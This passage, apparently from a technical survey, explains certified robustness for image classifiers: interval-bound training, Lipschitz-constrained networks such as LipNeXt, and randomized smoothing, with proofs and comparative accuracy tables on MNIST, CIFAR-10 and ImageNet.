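The advantage of intervals depends on the radius, however. CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, and an adjustable weight can shift the training loss back to pure intervals. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned this weight automatically along with the other training settings. On CIFAR-10, the best settings still used the linear bounds at 2/255 but almost eliminated them at 8/255. At 2/255, one tuned CROWN-IBP network had 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for a tuned IBP network.

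### Bounding less than the whole ball

Training on interval bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy. The half-widths grow with the size of the weights in every layer, so keeping the half-widths small restricts what the network can learn, and restricts it more as ε grows.

SABR reduces this cost by bounding only part of the ball. It runs PGD to find a point with a high loss, then applies IBP to a small box around that point, with radius λε for some λ below 1. If λ is 0.1, the box covers only a share 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball around a CIFAR-10 image. MTL-IBP still bounds the whole ball but mixes the result with the loss at the point x′ that PGD finds:

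$$(1-\tau)\,L(z(x'), y) + \tau\, L(\hat z, y).$$

At τ = 0 this is adversarial training, and at τ = 1 it is pure IBP.

With either method, a low training loss no longer proves that a ball is clear, because the loss can be lower than the true maximum. Any certificate has to come from a verifier after training, and verification takes more work. Kaulen and colleagues quote results for the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, where bounds without branching certified 51.4% of test images and branch and bound certified 63.2%. The difference of about 12 points consists of robust images that the relaxations alone could not certify.

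### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues retuned the main methods on the same seven-layer network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, under ℓ∞ changes:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.5% / about 0% | 99.4% / about 0% | 88.7% / about 0% | 78.7% / about 0% |
| IBP | 98.9% / 98.3% | 98.5% / 93.8% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
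| SABR | 99.1% / 98.4% | 98.7% / 93.7% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2% / 98.4% | 98.7% / 93.9% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |

On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one point compared with PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it lowers clean accuracy by at least 24 points, and even the standard network's clean accuracy of 91.3% is low by current standards. The certified networks are still about as robust as the PGD network. Under attack at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network scored 36.0% and the PGD network 35.9%, while a stronger form of adversarial training reached 42.5%. Much of the gap to the record of 75% under attack therefore comes from the larger networks and extra data used to set it, not from certification.

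Ladner and colleagues report that newer MTL-IBP networks reach certified accuracies of up to 66.0% at 2/255, with 83.5% clean accuracy, and 35.5% at 8/255, with 57.2% clean accuracy. A wider network at 2/255 had 85.4% clean accuracy but only 60.3% certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of test images for the wider network, even with 1,000 seconds per image, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be the more robust of the two.

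Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images, which inflates the results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method had a worse trade-off between clean and certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. They also found that progress at ε = 8/255 has stalled. Carefully tuned, plain IBP reaches 35.4% certified accuracy, as much as the methods meant to replace it, and the best figure is only 3.5 points above the 32.0% reached in 2018.

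Some recent gains at smaller radii come from distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a teacher network. Melis and colleagues train a network so that its output on attacked images matches an adversarially trained teacher's output on the clean ones, and they use IBP to compute the bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses a related method and improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 points at 2/255. It leaves 8/255 out of its comparison because networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant have long performed best there.

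## Networks with a limited rate of change

A verifier has to compute new bounds for every image. A certificate based on the network's Lipschitz constant L is much faster, because L and the scores from one ordinary pass through the network are enough to compute a certified radius.

Most of this work measures changes in ℓ2, where a constant of L means that

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

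Write c for the change in the list of scores. The gap between the predicted class y and a rival j then changes by $c_y - c_j$. Among all changes c of a given length, the gap falls most when y's score drops, j's score rises by the same amount and the other scores stay where they are. Each of the two scores then moves by ‖c‖₂/√2, so the gap falls by √2‖c‖₂, which is at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. The score margin $\phi_y(x)$ is the gap to the closest rival, so no change shorter than

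$$\frac{\phi_y(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the label. For a gap of 1.2 and L = 1, this radius is 0.85.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and applied it to large networks. They credit Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) with an earlier guarantee based on how fast the scores can change near one particular input. That local constant can give a larger radius, but it is hard to compute, and the 2017 guarantee covered only networks with one hidden layer.

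The usual test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in ℓ2, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. They are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because a certificate at 108/255 in ℓ2 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 2/255.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the usual method multiplies the constants of its layers. If two successive layers each lengthen any difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 2, together they lengthen it by a factor of at most 4. Ten such layers give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a score gap of 5 then certifies a radius of 5/(1,024√2), or about 0.0035. This radius is too small to cover even the smallest change to a stored image, because changing one colour value of one pixel by a single intensity level has length 1/255, or about 0.0039.

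The product is often far above the true constant, because one layer may shrink the directions that the previous one stretched. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case with two ReLU units, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by ReLU(−1000y). The output is always zero, yet the product is a million. The paper also cites measurements on real networks in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

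Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each approximation shrinks the certified radius on a small network with ordinary training. Using the product instead of the network's true constant shrank it by a factor of about 40. Using the global constant instead of a local one shrank it by only another factor of 1.13, and the radius certified with the local constant was 1.82 times smaller than the distance that the DeepFool attack found. The certified radius was therefore about 80 times smaller than DeepFool's distance, mostly because of the product.

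Even the tightest possible bound on L would give ordinary networks only small certified radii. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The score gap is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the certificate formula, any valid L for this network must be at least about 100.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the computed bounds for standard networks vacuous and instead uses local estimates to detect attacks. An altered image that has only just crossed the boundary must have a small score gap, so the paper's detectors reject inputs with small gaps. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the network lowered this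 to 32.2%.

### Layers with a constant of 1

If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is 1 at any depth. A linear layer achieves this when its weight matrix W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix I. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector v:

$$\|Wv\|_2^2 = v^\top W^\top W v = v^\top v = \|v\|_2^2.$$

Layers that shrink differences also have a constant of at most 1, but they reduce the distance that can be certified. Thirty layers that each shrink a difference by 10% leave only about 4% of it, so the gaps between scores are small, and the certificate still divides them by √2. ReLU has a similar drawback because it discards all differences between negative values. Designers of these networks often replace it with the absolute value or an activation that sorts values in pairs, because the slopes of these functions never drop to zero.

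An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. Most constructions therefore let gradient descent adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer from it. Four common ones, which Brau and colleagues set out with several others, use the matrix A = θ − θᵀ or a diagonal matrix D whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ:

| Construction | Weight matrix or layer | Property |
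|---|---|---|
| AOL (almost-orthogonal) | θD^(−1/2) | constant at most 1 |
| SLL (residual) | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | constant at most 1 |
| Cayley map | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | orthogonal |
| Exponential map | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | orthogonal |

AOL divides the columns of θ by larger numbers when they overlap. If the columns are at right angles to each other, it scales each one to length 1, and the resulting matrix is orthogonal when θ is square. An SLL layer whose θ is a single column of length 1, with b = 0, turns the component t of the input along that column into −|t| and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

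The exponential map produces an orthogonal matrix because transposing A reverses its sign, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse. In two dimensions, A has the entries a and −a off the diagonal, and the exponential map gives a rotation by the angle a. The Cayley map gives a rotation by 2 arctan a, which never reaches a half turn. More generally, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that the Cayley map cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that reverses some direction.

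### Training for large score gaps

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself make a classifier robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same decision boundary. The gaps between scores shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. Training has to produce large gaps while the constant stays fixed.

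Cross-entropy does some of this if L is small. With two classes, a score gap of 10 already gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, and the loss then gains almost nothing from a larger gap. A network with L = 128 can have such a gap when the boundary is only 0.055 away, but a network with L = 1 needs a distance of at least 7.1. Standard training therefore keeps pushing the boundary outwards for longer when L is small. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several values of L:

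| L | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Certified, ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

At L = 1 the network loses so much clean accuracy that it certifies fewer images than at L = 4. A comparable unconstrained network with PGD training had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under the same attack. The latter is higher than in any row of the table, but this network has no robustness certificate.

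Chiron and colleagues propose choosing L so that the network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On CIFAR-10 this gave L ≈ 35, with 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. Other values of L make the network much more robust.

The loss can also include the radius directly. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2Lε to every score except the correct class's before computing the loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by more than √2Lε, which is the condition for a certificate at radius ε. In 2021, Leino and colleagues instead gave the network an extra class whose score is the second-highest of the original scores plus √2Lε. If the extra class doesn't have the highest score, the prediction has a certificate at radius ε.

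Leino and colleagues also noticed that the product of layer constants became tight during this training. Kuang and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights, so training that penalizes the product can move to weights with a smaller product while barely changing the function.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most networks with a limited rate of change had at most a few tens of millions of weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. One obstacle is the amount of computation needed at every training step to construct orthogonal matrices from θ and to compute gradients through that construction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed this construction in *LipNeXt* and trained networks with up to two billion weights.

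They start with an orthogonal matrix X and update it by multiplication:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A),$$

where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient, with Aᵀ = −A. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, X stays on the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface that these matrices form.

Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but a few terms of the series suffice for small updates. Hu and colleagues stop at I + A + A²/2 if the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. For a 2 × 2 matrix at that limit, omitting the remaining terms lengthens vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million per step. These errors add up, so Hu and colleagues replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

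An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to +1 or −1. In one dimension, this is because the weights of a distance-preserving convolution, treated as a vector, must be at right angles to every shifted copy of that vector. If a copy is shifted until only the first and last non-zero weights overlap, the product of those two weights must be zero. Two non-zero weights cannot have a product of zero, so the first and last must be the same weight.

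This argument works only if the image is large enough that the shifted copy doesn't wrap around and overlap a second time. The published theorem omits this condition. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the weights ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ also preserve all lengths. The small convolutions that image networks normally use meet the condition.

A convolution whose only nonzero weight is 1 shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts in place of convolutions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a sixteenth of them move one position in each of the four directions, and further orthogonal matrices mix them again. The block then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy also fell, to 79.0%, when all the channels were shifted, possibly because the network lost information about where things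 were in the image.

The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, all trained without synthetic images. SOC is a convolutional version of the exponential map. LiResNet and BRONet are the strongest recent predecessors.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
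| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet in certified accuracy grows with the radius, from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 3.4 at 108/255. AOL and SLL remain ahead at the largest radius, but their clean accuracy is much lower. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting and add synthetic images to counter it. With these images and 512 million weights, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%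 at the three radii. BRONet with synthetic images reached 87.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and for a radius of 1, which is common in work on probabilistic certificates. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Network | Weights | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
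| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The gain at radius 1 is large, but at radius 36/255 the larger LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet, despite having 23 times as many weights. BRONet was trained with synthetic images in this comparison, and LipNeXt was not. An epoch took less time for the one-billion-weight LipNeXt (8.9 minutes) than for BRONet (10.5 minutes). On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

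Part of this speed comes from training with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Software for other networks has already produced false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on the original code of Leino and colleagues. That code could underestimate a layer's constant and so overstate the radius. It certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even from a certifier that computes exactly, because the network still rounds numbers when it runs. Murray proposes bounding this rounding error separately over the whole ball.

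### When the certificate equals the distance

With two classes, the sign of a single score s(x) is enough to determine the label. If s has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is |s(x)|, with no factor of √2. If s is also a signed distance function, this radius equals the true distance from x to the boundary.

For the two concentric spheres, the score s(x) = ‖x‖₂ − 1.15 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies the full distance of 0.15 for every input. Halving the score doesn't move the boundary, but if we still know only that the constant is at most 1, we can certify only 0.075. More generally, the certified distance is smaller than the true distance whenever the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz bound L allows between the input and the boundary.

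With more classes, the factor of √2 can make the certified distance fall further short of the true distance to the decision boundary. The factor allows for the top score falling while its rival's score rises equally fast. If only the top score falls, closing a gap of 1.2 at L = 1 takes a distance of at least 1.2, but the certificate still gives 0.85.

The shortfall can be very large in trained networks. In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the network with L = 128 certified 0.8% of images at a radius of 0.14, yet 32.8% survived AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5. Low certified accuracy at a large L is therefore weak evidence of where the boundary is.

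Signed distance functions are also unusually easy to attack. Their gradient has length 1 and points towards or away from the nearest boundary point, so a single step of length |s(x)| reaches the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that, among the most accurate classifiers, the signed distance to the best boundary gives the largest certificates. For photographs, the best boundary is unknown, so nobody can write this function down.

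### What the constraint costs

A constant of 1 also doesn't restrict the shape of the decision boundary, because any boundary, however intricate, has a signed distance function with that constant. Béthune and colleagues confirmed this flexibility by training a network with a constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. They attributed much of the low accuracy in earlier work to the scale of the loss. With a suitable scale, a small convolutional network with a constant of 1 reached 88.2% on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

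These results are about accuracy, and an accurate network can still have tiny certified radii. But CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for accurate classifiers whose scores change slowly around the images, so in principle the data allow both high accuracy and large certified radii. It is less certain that networks built from these layers can represent such classifiers. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that some of these architectures can approximate every function with a constant of 1 when the network has a single output, but the question is still open for networks that output several class scores.

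On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that these networks are limited more by learning than by what they can represent. The larger LipNeXt did worse at large radii until it trained on synthetic images, and a limit on what it could represent would not explain that. Brau and colleagues also cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

The results on ImageNet are less clear. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy is 57.0%, well below GoogLeNet's 69% in the 2015 DeepFool experiments, and accuracy still improves as the networks get wider. This could mean the current networks are too small, or that the constraint makes them inefficient for their size.

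The constraint also excludes standard transformers, the architecture behind most large AI models. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so their slope, like that of x², has no upper limit. Researchers have built versions of attention with a bounded slope, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

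## Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer, because it uses only the classifier's answers and needs no bound on its layers. It replaces the original classifier f with a new one, g. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise η is Gaussian, which means that each coordinate shifts by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ:

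$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for such a classifier, but their radius was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

### Why voting moves the boundary

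Suppose the input is a single number and f outputs "blue" everywhere except in a narrow strip from 0.01 to 0.05, where it outputs "red". At x = 0, the boundary of f is only 0.01 away. With σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of x spread over a range much wider than the strip, and only 3.2% of them land in it. No other position of x puts more than 3.2% of the copies there, so g outputs "blue" everywhere and has no decision boundary.

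The boundary of g lies where two labels tie in the vote. A thin spike of the wrong label that reaches close to an image gets few votes because it fills little of the space around the image. But voting also removes thin regions that f classified correctly. If red were a real class that occurred only in that strip, g would never predict it.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, but its typical size along any single direction is only 0.5. An attacker's perturbation points in one direction, so whether it can change the outcome of the vote depends on its length relative to 0.5, not 194.

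### The theorem and its worst case

Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the most common class, A, and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

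To prove this, they worked out the worst possible f. Take two classes. All we know is that the region where f answers A holds a share $p_A$ of the noise cloud around x. The attacker moves the image by δ, and the cloud moves with it. The worst region for A holds the required share of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

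$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region collects the points with the lowest ratios first, so it is a half-space: everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)

A half-space that holds a share $p_A$ of the old cloud has its flat boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) from x. After the move, A's share of the votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_A$) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹($p_A$). With two classes, this limit equals R because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). With more classes, the worst region for B is a second half-space on the far side, and A's and B's shares become equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

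With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 0.84), or 0.42. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16.

The vote shares alone don't justify a radius larger than R, because f could be the half-space. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes nothing, so g is the same classifier and R is the distance given by the linear formula. For other classifiers, R can greatly underestimate how far x can move without changing g's answer. In the strip example, g never changes its answer, but R at x = 0 is only 0.93.

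Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a second proof, based on Lipschitz constants. If $p_c(x)$ is the vote share of class c at x, then Φ⁻¹($p_c(x)$) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. When the image moves by δ, this value falls by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ for class A and rises by at most the same amount for class B, so the two cannot meet before ‖δ‖₂ reaches R. Smoothing therefore limits how fast the scores can change without constraining the network's weights.

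### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then count its votes among 100,000 new copies. From this count they compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and they assume all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%.

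Sampling also imposes a ceiling. If the true share is p, then n votes are unanimous with probability pⁿ, so after 100,000 unanimous votes the lower limit is

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993.$$

With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of only 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9, even if g is robust at any distance. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The decision boundary of the base classifier f may still be right next to the image, so running f once to save time loses the guarantee. The certificate also covers only wrong answers, not abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie, which makes a classifier with a limited number of votes abstain.

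### The first results and adversarial training

Ordinary networks tolerate random noise several times as long as the distance to their decision boundary, but smoothing uses far larger noise, with a length of about 97 on ImageNet even at σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f, a ResNet-50, on images with the same amount of noise as in the vote. At σ = 0.25, g had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

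Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Prediction needs fewer votes than certification, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes. With that many votes, g labelled 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%.

Salman and colleagues improved f with adversarial training. They searched for a change to each image that lowered the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, then trained f on noisy copies of the altered image. This raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Training f with ordinary adversarial examples gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than their method. The smoothing theorem holds for any f, so the certificates are as valid as before.

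### Removing the noise first

The theorem also allows f to consist of two networks, one to remove the noise and one to classify the result. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model for the first step. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from inputs of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·η, where x is a training image, η is noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls as the noise increases. Carlini and colleagues choose the noise level at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy copy by √α to match the training format, and run the denoiser once.

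A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, which gives sharper pictures. But each step also adds a little new noise, and the model fills in details that were not in the original photograph. Classifiers were more accurate on the blurrier images produced by a single step.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a published diffusion model with BEiT, a transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy, and retrained neither. The table compares certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii with the 2019 results:

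| Method | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
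| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. A larger σ raises the ceiling but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. These figures come from samples of 500 and 1,000 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3, it certifies 13.1% of images, while the method of Salman and colleagues reaches 20% and an ensemble method from 2021 reaches 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds features of the wrong class when the noise is very strong. They also used 10,000 votes per image instead of 100,000, which probably lowered the result too. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows at most 3 dissenting votes out of 10,000, but about 100 out of 100,000.

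Some of the gain also comes from extra training data, since BEiT had trained on more images than ImageNet contains. Carlini and colleagues tested this effect on CIFAR-10, where a classifier with outside training data reached 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 55.7% for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

The two networks together have 857 million weights, and every vote requires a pass through both. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor with a batch size of 32. A certificate takes more than four hours if that is the time for one noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

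### Work since 2025

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what the denoiser gets wrong. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, so the denoised image is

$$x + \sigma\,(\eta - \hat\eta),$$

where η is the true noise, scaled to standard deviation 1, and η̂ is the estimate. Any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ, and the classifier never saw such images in training. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to a high loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. They leave the diffusion model alone, so a vote costs no more than before. They report the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet, as well as on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

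*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses several denoising steps, but guides them. At σ between 1 and 2, one version had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. The test covered only 250 ImageNet images, so each image accounts for 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

The number of passes remains the main practical obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that a tight certificate takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes. Their method runs the network once, treats most of it as linear around the image to estimate how the scores would vary under noise, and then draws the votes from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate. They report that this makes certification almost ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

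Lin and colleagues argue that their certificates are still valid, but this is doubtful. The confidence interval accounts for randomness in the draws from the fitted distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is also meant for small noise, and smoothing uses large noise. The certificates are therefore weaker evidence than those based on real votes.

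### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink

An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one intensity level. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 votes, certifying that ℓ2 radius requires a noise standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

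Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes one can certify from the vote shares under Gaussian noise form exactly the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ∞ ball from the conversion is already the largest that fits inside it, so a better conversion can't certify a larger one.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help either if the noise is still independent across coordinates. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate, and f compares the average of all the coordinates with a threshold. Averaging shrinks the noise to s/√d and makes it nearly normal, but an ℓ∞ attacker can still shift the average by the full ε. The majority vote changes once ε exceeds Φ⁻¹($p_A$) × s/√d. A certificate that uses only the vote shares must hold for this f too, so its ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed that value. The attack works for the same reason as the one on 10,000 weak coordinates in the linear example.

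Higher resolution alone doesn't shrink the ℓ∞ radius, R/√d. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, but Cohen and colleagues show that R also doubles if f first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, because f then tolerates twice as much noise.

On CIFAR-10, where √d is only 55, the converted certificates are useful at small radii. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images using a model with 86.2% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 66.0% certified by the newest networks trained with interval bounds. They chose this model from a set that included some models trained on extra data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and their best models certify about 25%, compared with 35.4% for interval training. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that conversion from ℓ2 still gives smoothing's best ℓ∞ certificates.

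### Compared with deterministic certificates

At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 57% and 37% with a small fraction of the weights, and neither network used outside data. The diffusion method, which also uses smoothing, reached 77.1% and 54.3%. At a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, LipNeXt has 41.2% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the results at 0.5 imply that at 0.14 the ResNet-50 has at least 49% and the diffusion method at least 71.1%.

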